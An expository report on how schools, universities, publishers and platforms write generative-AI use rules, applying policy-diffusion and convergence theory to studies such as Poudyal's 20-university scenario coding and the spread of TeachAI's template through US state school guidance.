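# Institutional AI-Use Rules: Whether Schools, Universities, Publishers and Platforms Converge or Fragment

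## Who writes AI-use rules and how rules spread

An AI-use rule is an institution's statement of whether its members may use generative AI for a task, on what conditions, and with what disclosure. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code in reply to a plain-language request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, teachers, journal editors and website moderators were receiving work that a machine might have written, and almost no laws covered how to handle it. So institutions wrote their own rules, often after looking at what others had already written. A graduate student who teaches a class, submits papers to a journal and answers questions on a programming site may now be subject to half a dozen such rules at once.

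### Four kinds of rule-maker

School authorities are the ministries, state education departments, districts and boards that oversee primary and secondary schools. They control school devices, networks and accounts, so they can switch a tool off for every pupil at once, and they can discipline pupils and staff. Their technical control covers only the school's own equipment, so a pupil with a phone at home can still use a blocked tool.

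Universities control marks, degrees and enrolment, and their sanctions run from a reduced mark to expulsion. Under Stanford Law School's *Use of Generative AI Technology*, unauthorized use may bring a lower grade (including an F), a referral to the university's disciplinary office, or both. Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Wording Matters*, collected 694 policy and guidance documents from 101 highly ranked US universities and found that 87 of them threaten academic penalties. All 101 also gave some version of the instruction to check with the instructor first, so teachers often decide what counts as an offence under the university's sanctions.

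Publishers and conferences control what gets published. (In computing, conference papers carry much of the weight that journal articles carry elsewhere.) They can reject a manuscript without review, retract an article after publication, or bar an author from submitting again. A student newspaper has the same power on a smaller scale. The Stanford Daily's *Newsroom Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* treats AI-generated text as plagiarism if the writer has not disclosed it to the editors.

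Platforms and online projects include question-and-answer sites, social networks, online encyclopedias and open-source software projects, whose code anyone may read and offer to change. Their moderators can delete a post, refuse a piece of code, or suspend the account behind it, but many contributors use pseudonyms, and a banned person can sometimes return under another name.

Schools, universities, publishers and platforms also differ in how easily people can leave them. A family cannot easily change school districts over a homework rule, but an author rejected by one journal can submit to another the same day.

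### From bans to conditional permission

The quickest responses were bans. In December 2022 Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers written with ChatGPT because too many of them were wrong. In January 2023 New York City's public schools blocked the tool on their networks and devices, and the journal *Science* banned AI-generated text in its papers. New York lifted its block that May, and *Science* began allowing disclosed AI use that November.

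Universities have been settling on rules between a ban and open permission. Stanford adopted its guidance in 2023. According to *Governing Generative AI at Stanford*, the default in force still treats AI help with coursework like help from another person, so using it to substantially complete an assignment breaks the university's Honor Code. Other institutions have replaced interim rules with standing ones. On 1 August 2026, for example, Columbia Law School replaced its interim policy with a default policy for the whole academic year.

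One reason for the shift away from bans is that a ban needs a way of catching those who break it. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, read 55 policy documents, mostly from universities and sector bodies, and found that 23 took a position on software that claims to detect AI-written text. Sixteen of those rejected it and one required it. Of the 55 documents, 24 allow AI within limits, 14 leave the matter to staff, and only four prohibit it by default. The sample leans towards Britain and includes about ten publishers' policies, and a single person coded the documents. The figures also date from one moment in 2026, so they cannot show how many institutions started from a ban.

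Some institutions still prohibit AI. The Stanford Daily's policy, updated in July 2026, forbids AI in drafting and editing, including grammar tools such as Grammarly, but allows it as a search engine. Other rules forbid AI unless the instructor allows it. Ho, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Silent on Code?*, found such rules at 12 of 27 Canadian institutions: eight of 13 polytechnics and four of 14 research universities. One analyst could classify these rules as prohibitions and another as leaving the decision to staff, so a count of bans depends heavily on how they are classified.

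### Binding rules, guidance and defaults

A binding rule is a policy, procedure or statute whose breach can bring punishment. Guidance is official explanation or advice that does not itself bind. Columbia University publishes the same sentence as both. *Academic Violations*, part of its student conduct rules, prohibits generative AI in assignments and exams "absent a clear statement from a course instructor granting permission". The provost's office repeats the sentence as advice on its *Generative AI* page and cites the page of the conduct rules that contains it.

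More often, institutions issue advice without a formal policy. Ho and colleagues, who had an AI system code the documents and checked the sources themselves, found a formal policy naming AI at eight of their 27 institutions and only guidelines at the other 19. The texts also vary in tone. *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI* (Mak, Clear and colleagues, 2025) places 21 university policies on a spectrum from statements of principle to rules about compliance and misconduct, with the University of Trento near the first end and the University of Utah near the second.

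Guidance can fill gaps in binding rules. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (Poudyal, 2026) applied 15 scenarios of student conduct to the public documents of 20 Australian universities, for 300 combinations in total. In 100 of these, the binding documents did not address generative AI, but guidance clarified the position in 88 of them.

Guidance needs a default rule for cases where no teacher, editor or moderator has said anything specific. At Curtin and RMIT, two universities in the study, the general binding rules did not address AI in any of the 15 scenarios. Under Curtin's guidance, students needed written permission, and only one scenario had no supportable answer. RMIT's guidance referred students to their course requirements but had no fallback for courses without any, and ten scenarios had no supportable answer.

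Default rules on AI use come in two main types. A permission-gated rule forbids AI use until someone with authority allows it. A disclosure-based rule allows some AI use by default if the user declares it. If an instructor has never mentioned AI, a student who keeps a chatbot-drafted paragraph in a history essay and discloses this in a footnote would break a permission-gated rule but might comply with a disclosure-based one.

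Suppose a student submits an essay with one AI-drafted paragraph, disclosed in a footnote but not authorized by anyone. The essay breaks the rules at Columbia, which treats unauthorized AI use like unauthorized assistance or plagiarism, even when the student discloses it. At a university with a disclosure-based rule, the footnote meets the main condition, and the essay is acceptable unless the paragraph exceeds any limit the university sets on AI-written text. Stanford's default fits neither design exactly. It treats help from AI like help from another person, so the outcome depends on whether a friend would have been allowed to draft the paragraph. Where the university leaves the decision to teachers and the teacher has said nothing, no rule settles the case.

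One of Poudyal's scenarios, a disclosed AI-drafted paragraph, is close to this case, and the 20 universities split four ways on it. The conduct was permitted with conditions at five, clearly prohibited at five and a potential breach at eight, while the documents at two did not support a defensible answer. Without the disclosure, the classification stayed the same at 14 universities and became stricter at four. All 20 had the same classification in a scenario with an explicit ban in the assignment instructions, though the student in that scenario had used AI only for an outline. The exact split is somewhat uncertain because a second coder working blind agreed with the first on only 43 of 75 sampled cases, though most disagreements were between neighbouring categories.

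A rule that requires disclosure of AI use is not disclosure-based if permission depends on something else. Cal Poly's *Rationales for Updates to Academic Integrity Policy*, from a public university in California, states that students must always disclose AI use and that instructors must opt in before students may use it, so disclosure there serves only as a record of use.

### How one institution's rule reaches another

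Political scientists use the term policy diffusion for the process by which one institution's adoption of a rule changes the chance that others adopt it. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (Connor and Clauset, 2018) describes how laws usually spread between American states. A few states adopt a law, many follow in quick succession, and the rest adopt it later, so the running total traces an S. A national law can cut the curve short by bringing in every state at once. The paper also tests whether traits of the early adopters, such as their wealth or the professionalism of their legislatures, predict which laws go national. Across 170 policies, the predictions were right about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for guessing that no law would go national. This small improvement is a reason not to assume that a rule will become the standard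 because a famous institution had it first.

The S-curve does not explain why later adopters follow earlier ones. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) distinguished four mechanisms by which policies spread, using antismoking laws in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. They estimated the chance that each city would pass a law it did not yet have in a given year, and built a separate measure for each mechanism.

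**Learning** means adopting a policy because it worked elsewhere. They measured this by the share of a state's population already living under such a local law, reasoning that more trials give more to learn from. A university learns in this sense when it drops detection software after seeing other universities accuse innocent students.

**Competition** means considering how people will respond if neighbours' rules differ. A town that bans smoking in restaurants may lose diners to the next town. To measure this pressure, Shipan and Volden divided the population of cities within ten miles that had no such ban by the city's own population. If neither had a ban, a small town beside a city five times its size scored 5.0, and the city scored 0.2. Similarly, a journal may fear that a strict rule on AI editing will send manuscripts to a rival. Competition can also make rules more uniform when everyone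 gains from sharing the same arrangement, as authors would from a single disclosure form.

**Imitation** means copying an institution in order to resemble it. Unlike learning, which focuses on the policy, imitation focuses on who adopted it. A study of how policies spread between cities gives the example of a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. It tested for imitation by checking whether the nearest larger city had already acted. A small college imitates when it adopts a famous university's AI policy without asking how the policy has worked there.

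**Coercion** means that a more powerful body forces a choice or rules one out. In the smoking case, a state could pass its own law or forbid cities to pass stricter ones, and either step made local laws less likely. With AI, coercion can instead increase the number of local rules. If a state orders every school district to adopt an AI policy by a certain date, every district will adopt one.

Shipan and Volden found evidence that antismoking laws spread among cities through learning, economic competition, imitation and coercion. Imitation faded soon after the leading city acted, while the other effects lasted longer, and larger cities learned more and imitated less. Shipan and Volden could treat wide adoption as a sign of success because antismoking laws were seldom repealed and health research had shown that they worked. That is harder to assume for AI-use rules, because institutions wrote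 many of the first ones within months, before anyone had results to learn from. Imitation is therefore the likelier explanation for why early rules resembled each other.

In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), DiMaggio and Powell gave a second, sociological account of why organizations grow alike. They argued that once organizations form a recognizable field, their leaders' separate efforts to change them make them more similar, a result they called isomorphism. They named three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from bodies on which an organization depends, as when a university rewrites its assessment rules because its regulator will ask to see them. Mimetic pressure leads organizations to copy others, typically under uncertainty, as when a school district that does not know what works borrows the policy of a district it respects. Normative pressure comes from the professions.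 Two editors at rival journals who trained in the same discipline and follow the same code of ethics may draft the same clause without having read each other's.

Shipan and Volden's four mechanisms and DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures both include coercion and imitation. DiMaggio and Powell add shared professional norms but leave out competition, because they held that the state and the professions had replaced the market as the force that remakes organizations. Both lists are needed to explain publishing, since journals compete for papers and their editors share a profession. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of this research, adds that many studies reversed cause and effect by treating similarity as the cause of diffusion, when it is one possible result. Rules can spread and still end up different, because each adopter edits what it takes.

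The mechanisms are hard to tell apart in real cases. Stanford's disciplinary office ruled that, where an instructor is silent, AI use "shall be treated analogously to assistance from another person". Cal Poly's 2025–26 text has AI help "treated as analogous to assistance from another person". Such close wording is unlikely to be a coincidence, but Cal Poly may have judged that Stanford's default worked, wanted the prestige of following a well-known neighbour, or drawn on a third text that both universities knew. Model policies, which one body writes for others to adopt or adapt, raise the same problem on a larger scale.

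Universities can have similar AI-use rules without copying one another, because their older misconduct rules may already have been similar. They had rules against plagiarism and ghostwriting in 2022, and many extended these to AI. Mak and colleagues quote University of Waterloo guidance that all existing university policies still apply to AI. Poudyal likewise found that existing offences such as contract cheating and fabrication were often enough to settle cases of major AI drafting and invented references without a new clause.

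### Convergence, arbitrage and gaps

Institutions' AI-use rules converge when they become more alike over time. Rules can converge at one level and diverge at another. For example, universities may all come to require disclosure while their courses increasingly differ on what students may do. Differences between rules are not necessarily failures. Poudyal distinguishes universities that reach different but clear answers, which may reflect deliberate choices about teaching, from universities whose documents give no answer.

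Fragmentation means that several uncoordinated rules govern the same conduct or person. It can exist inside one institution. Among the US universities that Mehreen and colleagues studied, the median had six AI documents from four offices. A Stanford law student who writes for the campus newspaper must follow the law school's policy, any rule an instructor sets, and the newspaper's ban on AI editing. The newspaper forbids AI grammar checks, but in an ordinary Stanford course with no rule of its own, such a check would count like a friend's proofreading.

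Differences between AI-use rules give people a reason to choose where to study, submit or post in order to fall under a laxer rule, much as some diners cross a town line to smoke. Whether they do so depends on what they know about the rules and how hard it is to move. An undergraduate is unlikely to change university over a default rule but might well choose a different section of the same course.

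An oversight gap is AI use that no rule covers, or that a rule covers but nobody checks. For example, 16 of 20 Australian universities had no supportable answer in their documents on whether a student may use AI to find sources and then verify each one. Mehreen and colleagues found the second kind of gap when they interviewed 20 students and 20 instructors. The instructors had rules to apply but lacked reliable ways to verify that students had followed them, and students said fear of penalties and stigma discouraged them from admitting AI use.

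## How to measure whether rules are converging

Knill (2005), introducing a journal issue on why countries' policies grow alike, defined convergence as any increase in the similarity of one or more features of a policy across a given set of jurisdictions over a given period. Anyone who says that AI-use rules are converging therefore has to specify which features, institutions and period they mean.

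### Four senses of convergence

Most studies look for sigma-convergence, which means that policies are closer together at the end of a period than at the start. Where the policies are numerical, researchers compare the standard deviation (roughly, how far the values typically lie from their average) at the two dates. Beta-convergence means that institutions with weak rules catch up by tightening them faster than institutions with strict ones. Gamma-convergence refers to changes in rank, such as a lax university overtaking a strict one. Delta-convergence means that each institution's policy moves closer to an exemplary one.

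The same rules can converge in some of the four senses and diverge in another. Suppose that in 2023 University A asks students who use AI to declare one item, the name of the tool, while University B asks for three. By 2026, A asks for seven items and B for four. A started with fewer items and added six to B's one, so there is beta-convergence. The two have swapped ranks, which is gamma-convergence. If a sector body's model form has four items, the universities' combined distance from it has fallen from four to three, which is delta-convergence. But the gap between A and B has widened from two items to three, and the standard deviation has risen from 1 to 1.5, so they have diverged in the sigma sense. Some studies instead divide the standard deviation by the average, and by that measure A and B have converged, because both now ask for more items and the ratio has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27.

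Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, used only the sigma sense of convergence, but paired it with a second measure, the direction in which the average moves. If every university relaxes its ban by the same amount, the average shifts but the spread stays the same, so the rules have not converged. According to *From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026), British universities' first reactions in 2023 ranged from outright prohibition to cautious openness, and by 2024 the sector had moved toward responsible integration, with uneven implementation. This common account of how AI-use rules developed describes a shift in the average, but leaves open whether the universities ended up closer together.

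Measuring the direction of convergence also requires a scale with an agreed top and bottom, and AI-use rules rarely fit one. A university that lets students draft with AI but requires a full log of their prompts is laxer on use and stricter on disclosure than one that bans AI drafting and requires no log. Holzinger and Knill noted the same difficulty in media regulation, where a rule against harmful content looks strict or excessive depending on how much weight one gives to freedom of information.

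### Principle, written rule and verdict

Whether rules look alike also depends on how closely one examines them. *Methodological Pitfalls of Convergence Analysis* (Holzinger, 2006) compared every pair of 24 countries on 40 environmental measures between 1970 and 2000 at three levels: whether a policy existed, which instrument it used, and the exact limit it set. During the 1990s, the countries closed about half of the remaining gap in whether they had a policy, about 36 per cent of the gap in instruments, and only 18 per cent of the gap in limits.

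Convergence in AI-use rules can be measured at the level of the principle, the written rule and the verdict on a particular case. All 101 US universities that Mehreen and colleagues studied told students to check with the instructor first, so they fully agreed on that principle. Universities that share this principle can still write opposite default rules, with one forbidding AI use without permission and another allowing it if students disclose it. Even universities with the same type of default can disagree about whether a given essay breaks it.

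The choice of document also affects the result. Ansari coded each document separately, and four from King's College London received four different labels: unclear, left to staff, permitted with limits, and AI expected. One Oxford document left the decision to staff, and another prohibited AI. A researcher comparing King's with Oxford could therefore find agreement or opposite rules, depending on which document they used from each.

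### Fifteen student cases at 20 universities

Poudyal's scenarios keep the student's conduct the same across universities, so they measure how similar the verdicts are. Twelve of the 15 cases combine four amounts of AI help with three kinds of disclosure. The student has AI produce an outline, rewrite the student's language, draft one paragraph that stays in the essay, or generate most of a first draft. The student then fully discloses the help, does not disclose it, or makes a false declaration. In the other three cases, which are stress tests, the student uses AI to find sources and then verifies them independently, submits references that the AI invented, or discloses an AI outline although the assignment explicitly bans AI.

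On 21 and 22 July 2026, Poudyal collected 138 current public documents from the 20 universities and grouped them into two layers. Layer A held the 59 binding documents, and Layer B held those plus 79 guidance documents. Guidance could fill gaps in the binding documents but could not override a specific binding rule. Poudyal chose the universities for variety of region, type and prestige, so the results cannot be generalized to all Australian universities.

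Each pairing of a case with a university received one of five verdicts. "Clearly permitted" required direct authorization without conditions. "Permitted with conditions" covered use that was allowed if the student met stated requirements. "Potential policy breach" meant that a relevant provision might apply but its scope was ambiguous, and "clearly prohibited" meant that a provision directly forbade the conduct. "Indeterminate" meant that the documents were too thin or contradictory to support any answer. Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI coding agent, helped find passages and propose classifications, and Poudyal personally reviewed the 201 that a filter had flagged for ambiguity, conflict or reliance on guidance.

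Of the 300 classifications, 120 (40.0 per cent) were clearly prohibited, 97 (32.3 per cent) were potential breaches, 56 (18.7 per cent) were indeterminate and 27 (9.0 per cent) were permitted with conditions. None was clearly permitted, because a single requirement to ask or to disclose was enough to exclude a case from that category. The 40 per cent depends on the mix of cases. Six of the 15 involve a false declaration, invented references or defiance of an explicit ban, and those six account for 72 of the 120 clear prohibitions. In the other nine cases, 27 per cent of classifications were clearly prohibited.

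The binding layer, alone or in agreement with guidance, settled 188 of the classifications. Guidance supplied the operative rule in 109, and the two layers directly conflicted in the other three. The table shows how many universities received each verdict, leaving out "clearly permitted", which none received. The last column gives the entropy score explained below.

| Student's conduct | Permitted with conditions | Potential breach | Clearly prohibited | Indeterminate | Entropy |
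|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline, disclosed | 4 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 0.697 |
| Outline, not disclosed | 2 | 5 | 2 | 11 | 0.706 |
| Outline, false declaration | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 0.749 |
| Rewriting, disclosed | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0.801 |
| Rewriting, not disclosed | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.629 |
| Rewriting, false declaration | 0 | 8 | 11 | 1 | 0.525 |
| AI paragraph, disclosed | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0.801 |
| AI paragraph, not disclosed | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.629 |
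| AI paragraph, false declaration | 0 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0.532 |
| Major draft, disclosed | 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 0.749 |
| Major draft, not disclosed | 1 | 8 | 11 | 0 | 0.525 |
| Major draft, false declaration | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 | 0.402 |
| AI finds sources, student verifies | 3 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0.381 |
| Invented references | 0 | 8 | 11 | 1 | 0.525 |
| Outline, explicit ban | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.000 |

The documents were clearest about text that stays in the essay. The documents from eleven universities supported no answer about a disclosed AI outline, but nine of those eleven universities had a supportable answer when the AI rewrote the student's language. Rules on authorship and original work apply easily to rewritten sentences, but few of them mention planning.

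### Putting a number on disagreement

To compare the cases, Poudyal needed a single figure for how widely the 20 universities scattered, and used normalized Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ) / ln(5)

Here pᵢ is the share of universities that received verdict i, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over the five verdicts. A verdict that no university received adds zero to the sum. Dividing by ln(5), about 1.6094, scales the result to between 0 and 1. The score is 0 when all 20 universities receive the same verdict and 1 when each verdict goes to four universities.

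For disclosed rewriting, the counts are 5, 8, 5 and 2, or shares of 0.25, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10. Multiplying each share by its logarithm and reversing the sign gives 0.347, 0.367, 0.347 and 0.230. The unrounded terms add up to 1.2899, which divided by 1.6094 is 0.801. The disclosed AI paragraph has the same counts, so the two tie for the highest score in the study.

For verified source discovery, the counts are 3, 1 and 16, so the shares are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.80. The terms are 0.285, 0.150 and 0.179, which add up to 0.6129, and dividing by 1.6094 gives 0.381. By this score the universities are far more alike on finding sources than on rewriting, largely because 16 of them have no supportable answer. A student at any of those 16 has no more guidance than if the universities had disagreed.

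Holzinger faced the same problem with countries that had not yet adopted an environmental policy. When she counted two such countries as similar, overall similarity fell from 0.82 in 1970 to 0.74 in 2000, which looks like slight divergence. When she counted them as dissimilar, it rose from 0.03 to 0.65. She preferred the second method because the countries had clearly been adopting more of the same policies.

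Her method of comparing pairs also works on the Australian figures. Twenty universities form 190 pairs. On verified source discovery, 123 pairs match, but in 120 of them neither university has an answer. If such pairs count as similar, 65 per cent of pairs agree on source discovery and 26 per cent on disclosed rewriting. If they count as dissimilar, agreement on source discovery drops below 2 per cent, while agreement on rewriting barely changes.

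Entropy also ignores the order of the verdicts from permissive to strict. Ten universities that clearly prohibit something and ten that clearly permit it score 0.431, and so do ten that clearly prohibit it and ten that treat it as a potential breach. The score is therefore hard to interpret without the counts for each verdict.

Only the disclosed outline under an explicit ban has an entropy of 0. Without the ban, the same outline produced 11 indeterminate verdicts and one clear prohibition. The ban settled a question that the university's documents had left open. The universities agree that assignment instructions decide what is allowed, so two teachers at the same university can set opposite rules.

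Poudyal needed to compare both binding documents and guidance, as RMIT and Curtin show. Their general binding documents never address AI, so a comparison of those alone would rate the two universities as identical. But Curtin's guidance has a fallback and RMIT's does not, so ten cases had no supportable answer at RMIT, compared with one at Curtin. Ignoring binding documents would also be a mistake. Macquarie University's general binding policy did not mention AI either, but a separate binding document did, and none of its 15 cases was indeterminate.

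### How far to trust the verdicts

The blind second coder, who worked without AI, matched the original verdict in 43 of 75 sampled cases, or 57.3 per cent. Some matches would occur by chance, so Poudyal also reported Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible beyond chance. The reported figures imply chance agreement of about 29.5 per cent, so kappa is (0.573 − 0.295) / (1 − 0.295), or about 0.395, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.244 to 0.539. Poudyal calls this moderate agreement, but a widely used scale labels values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", the band below moderate.

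Judging what a set of documents implies for a particular student is harder than identifying the principles or topics they contain, because it leaves more room for interpretation. In *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), two people coded 36 guidance documents with yes-or-no questions, mostly about whether a topic appeared, and reached a kappa of 0.73. Poudyal's coders reached 0.824 on the narrower question of disclosure. Some of the disagreement between coders probably reflects real ambiguity in the rules.

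In 11 of the 32 disagreements, the original verdict was a potential breach and the second coder's was a clear prohibition. In ten more, the original was indeterminate and the second coder saw permission with conditions. The first kind of disagreement affects the ranking of the cases. If potential breach and clear prohibition become one category, and the divisor stays at ln(5), the score for disclosed rewriting falls from 0.801 to 0.532, and the disclosed outline then has the highest score, at 0.620. So the finding that universities differ most over rewriting and single paragraphs depends partly on how coders separate potential breaches from clear prohibitions. The unanimity under an explicit ban does not depend on that distinction, and neither does the large number of universities with no clear answer about outlines, although the second coder might have found conditional permission in some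 of those.

### Comparing wording instead of verdicts

Case-by-case classification takes a lot of reading, so many researchers use software to compare the texts instead. One method counts the exact phrases that two documents share. Memon and colleagues found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases across US state guidance on AI in schools. Such matches are good evidence of copying, since long runs of identical words rarely arise by accident. But the phrases overlap, so a single copied sentence of 30 words adds 21 to the total. The count also doesn't show which document influenced the other, and light paraphrasing can remove a match altogether.

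Sentence embeddings can detect paraphrase. The software turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists, and researchers calculate the cosine of the angle between two lists. A value of 1 means that the lists point the same way. In *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?*, Manikonda and Outlaw (2026) gathered AI policies from 130 US research universities and used this method to compare eight business schools' policies with those of their parent universities. Only the schools at Berkeley and Northwestern had policies close to the university's text. The other six schools' policies might still be compatible with their universities' policies, because a low score can result from a difference in subject, and the university documents concentrated on data security and procurement while the schools wrote about tools and teaching.

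High text-similarity scores can also mislead. An embedding model is likely to rate "Students may use AI unless the instructor forbids it" and "Students may not use AI unless the instructor permits it" as close, because they share a subject and nearly all their words. But if the instructor has said nothing, the first rule allows AI use and the second prohibits it. Conversely, an old rule against unauthorized assistance and a new rule on chatbots may be worded very differently and still prohibit the same essay.

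An even simpler method is to count types of word. Manikonda and Outlaw subtracted the number of weak words, such as "may" and "can", from the number of strong ones, such as "must" and "prohibited". The result was negative for 95 per cent of the universities, which they interpreted as cautious language that offers guidance without a mandate. But weak words also appear in strict rules, such as "students may use AI only with written permission", and in practical tips about what a tool can do. Manikonda and Outlaw also noted that several universities called their texts guidelines, which the analysis did not separate from binding policies.

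Researchers have checked keyword counts directly against human reading at least once. Illingworth (2026), in *What UK university AI policies actually do*, counted 77 keywords in 96 policies, and the results suggested that 86 per cent of the policies were mainly educational. A close reading of 19 of them showed that the count had misclassified 12, as Hauck (2026) reported in *From compliance to critical AI literacy*.

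### Why one date is not enough

Convergence means that rules become more similar over time, so measuring it requires data from different points in time. Poudyal's documents come from two days in July 2026, Memon and colleagues used only the latest version of each state's guidance, and Manikonda and Outlaw collected each university's policy once. All three studies therefore measured how similar rules were at one time. An entropy of 0.801 for disclosed rewriting would be evidence of convergence if the score had been 0.95 in 2023, and of divergence if it had been 0.4.

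The starting date needs as much care as the end date. Before ChatGPT, the 20 universities had no rules that named it, and a researcher who coded them all as indeterminate would get an entropy of 0. As universities then wrote clear rules, the score would rise, and the sector would seem to diverge simply because its members had begun to write rules. Holzinger found a comparable effect in limits on zinc discharges into rivers and lakes. Between 1970 and 2000 the number of countries with a limit grew from 2 to 16, and the standard dispersion measure indicated divergence throughout. But during the 1990s most of the limits moved closer together, and the apparent divergence in that decade was due to one outlier, Mexico.

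A few unusual members can change the result in a small sample. In Holzinger's data on the sulphur content of gas oil, 17 countries diverged between 1990 and 2000, but the group converged when Bulgaria was left out. A few unusual universities could have as large an effect in a sample of 20. A sound test would apply the same cases to the same universities at several dates, with the same coding rules and a consistent way of treating universities that had no answer. Poudyal recommends repeating the exercise over time, which would show whether universities are moving toward clearer defaults.

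One study has already tracked rules over several years, though within a single institution. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, used a language model to analyse 31,692 course syllabi from 2021 to 2025 at a large public university in Texas, according to Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds*. Academic integrity was the main concern about AI in 63 per cent of course materials in spring 2023 and in 49 per cent by autumn 2025. The highly restrictive policies that followed ChatGPT's release eased in every discipline except the arts and humanities. The average policy therefore became more permissive, but the gap between the arts and humanities and other disciplines may well have widened.

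## How US school guidance was copied from a few sources

American public schools are the best-documented case of institutions copying AI-use rules. Oregon's education department published the first state guidance on AI in schools in August 2023, and by August 2026 the departments of 35 states had issued some. This guidance does not bind local school districts, although a few states require every district to adopt a policy. Districts make most decisions about classroom conduct, including the rules under which pupils can be disciplined, and teachers apply those rules to particular assignments. A sentence about AI and homework can therefore pass from a national template to a state document, then to a district handbook and a classroom, and people can change it at every step.

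### A template for anyone to copy

State documents cite TeachAI's template more often than any other. TeachAI is an initiative that the computing-education nonprofit Code.org helped launch in 2023. Code.org and four other organizations wrote its toolkit for schools that year and published it under a Creative Commons licence. Anyone may adapt the text for non-commercial use if they credit the source and release their version on the same terms.

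TeachAI's *Sample Guidance*, part of the toolkit, is a complete model policy with notes on where to add local rules. It leaves the main decision to teachers, who "will clarify if, when, and how AI tools will be used", but is less clear about what applies when a teacher has said nothing. One clause is permission-gated, barring pupils from copying AI output without prior approval and documentation. But TeachAI's suggested wording for academic integrity policies is closer to a disclosure-based rule, treating AI-generated answers as plagiarism if the pupil does not cite them or passes them off as original. A district that adopted both would have no clear answer for a pupil who cites an AI-written paragraph that nobody approved.

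Officials took up the toolkit quickly. In TeachAI's launch announcement, *Schools Now Have Access to AI Guidance Toolkit*, North Dakota's school superintendent called it a practical guide for the state's approach. The California School Boards Association's *AI policy guide provides LEAs critical resources* recommended the toolkit to districts as a starting point, so a district could use the template without its state's involvement.

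West Virginia became the third state with school guidance on AI in January 2024, according to *Districts Are Hungry for AI Guidance. Here’s How One State Crafted It* (Klein, 2024). The current version, *Guidance, Considerations, and Intentions for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (West Virginia Department of Education, 2025), includes a note that the department takes part in TeachAI's work and adapted TeachAI's toolkit under its licence. Much of the chapter for schools and districts follows the toolkit's template clause by clause. Both texts include the sentence "Teachers will clarify if, when, and how AI tools should be used", and West Virginia's version adds "through discussions and modeling".

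Some of the differences make West Virginia's rules stricter. TeachAI's current text has "should not copy" where West Virginia's has "shall not copy". West Virginia also tied the borrowed clauses to state board policies on plagiarism and student conduct, whose penalties include detention. West Virginia is milder on detection software, advising teachers to refrain from using it for now because of doubts about its reliability, while under TeachAI's model policy teachers will not use it. TeachAI has revised the toolkit since West Virginia's staff consulted it in November 2023, so some of these differences may come from TeachAI's revisions.

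The Wyoming Department of Education's *Guidance for Wyoming School Districts on Developing Artificial Intelligence Use Policy* (2024) borrows from several sources. Its seven guiding principles have the same names as TeachAI's, in the same order, and many of the discussion questions under them match word for word. The department credited TeachAI for both, adapted its definitions of AI from Washington State's guidance, and based its four-step scale of permitted AI use on the work of four academics. Only some passages match TeachAI's template word for word, although Memon and colleagues describe Wyoming as using the template verbatim. Wyoming left out TeachAI's advice against detection software, for instance.

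Wyoming mostly copied questions for districts to answer, such as whether their guidance sufficiently covers plagiarism, while West Virginia copied rules. Two Wyoming districts could answer the same questions differently and adopt opposite policies, so shared wording in state documents does not guarantee similar rules in schools.

### What the 36 state documents share

Memon and colleagues compared the guidance of the 35 states and Puerto Rico, 1,539 pages in total, by recording whether each of the 36 documents covered a given topic. All except New Jersey's three-page text covered data privacy, academic integrity and algorithmic bias. Half discussed deepfakes, 42 per cent rural or underserved districts, 22 per cent AI companion apps (chatbots that act as friends or partners), and 14 per cent tribal or Indigenous communities.

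Yes-or-no coding gives a passing mention the same weight as a chapter. Hawaii's two pages of guidance and Illinois's 408 both count as covering privacy. The coding also hides disagreement between states. Hawaii, Washington and Mississippi all count as covering academic integrity, but according to Ballotpedia's *AI guidance issued by state departments of education*, Hawaii and Washington warned teachers against AI-detection tools, while Mississippi advised using them cautiously. The coding was also open to oversights. When the researchers had an AI model check 1,080 answers that their two coders had already agreed on, the model flagged 145, and the researchers changed 60.

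As a guide to where the content came from, the study recorded every outside source that each document named or linked to. It found 328 sources, with a median of 19 per document. The federal student-privacy law FERPA appeared in 29 documents, and TeachAI and the US Department of Education in 28 each. Code.org and Digital Promise, which both helped to write TeachAI's toolkit, appeared in 16 each. Even a single link in a further-reading list counted, so many of the 28 states may have copied nothing from TeachAI.

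Beyond these common sources, the states mostly cited different ones. Of the 328 sources, 219 were cited by only one state. The Jaccard similarity of two states is the number of sources both cite divided by the number either cites. It averaged 0.13 across all pairs of states. For comparison, two states that cite 20 and 18 sources, with four in common, would score 0.12.

States also cited one another's guidance and resources. The researchers counted 61 such cases, mostly citing the early documents from Oregon, North Carolina and Washington. California's guidance was also early, published in September 2023, but only four states cited it. In 53 of the 61 cases, the other state's work appeared only in a reference list, a footnote or a list of resources. In the other eight, the citing state explicitly adopted something specific and acknowledged the source. For example, Ohio and North Carolina built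 on Washington's "Human–AI–Human" model of classroom use, and North Dakota built on North Carolina's implementation roadmap.

At least four of the eight adoptions drew on Washington's guidance, which the study's first author co-wrote, as the paper discloses. A single author coded the citations between states and, on a second reading, reclassified two citations of Washington's guidance from references to adoptions. The change seems sound, because Wisconsin's text includes "borrowed from" and Wyoming's includes "As adapted from", but the result would be more secure if someone with no tie to Washington had done the coding.

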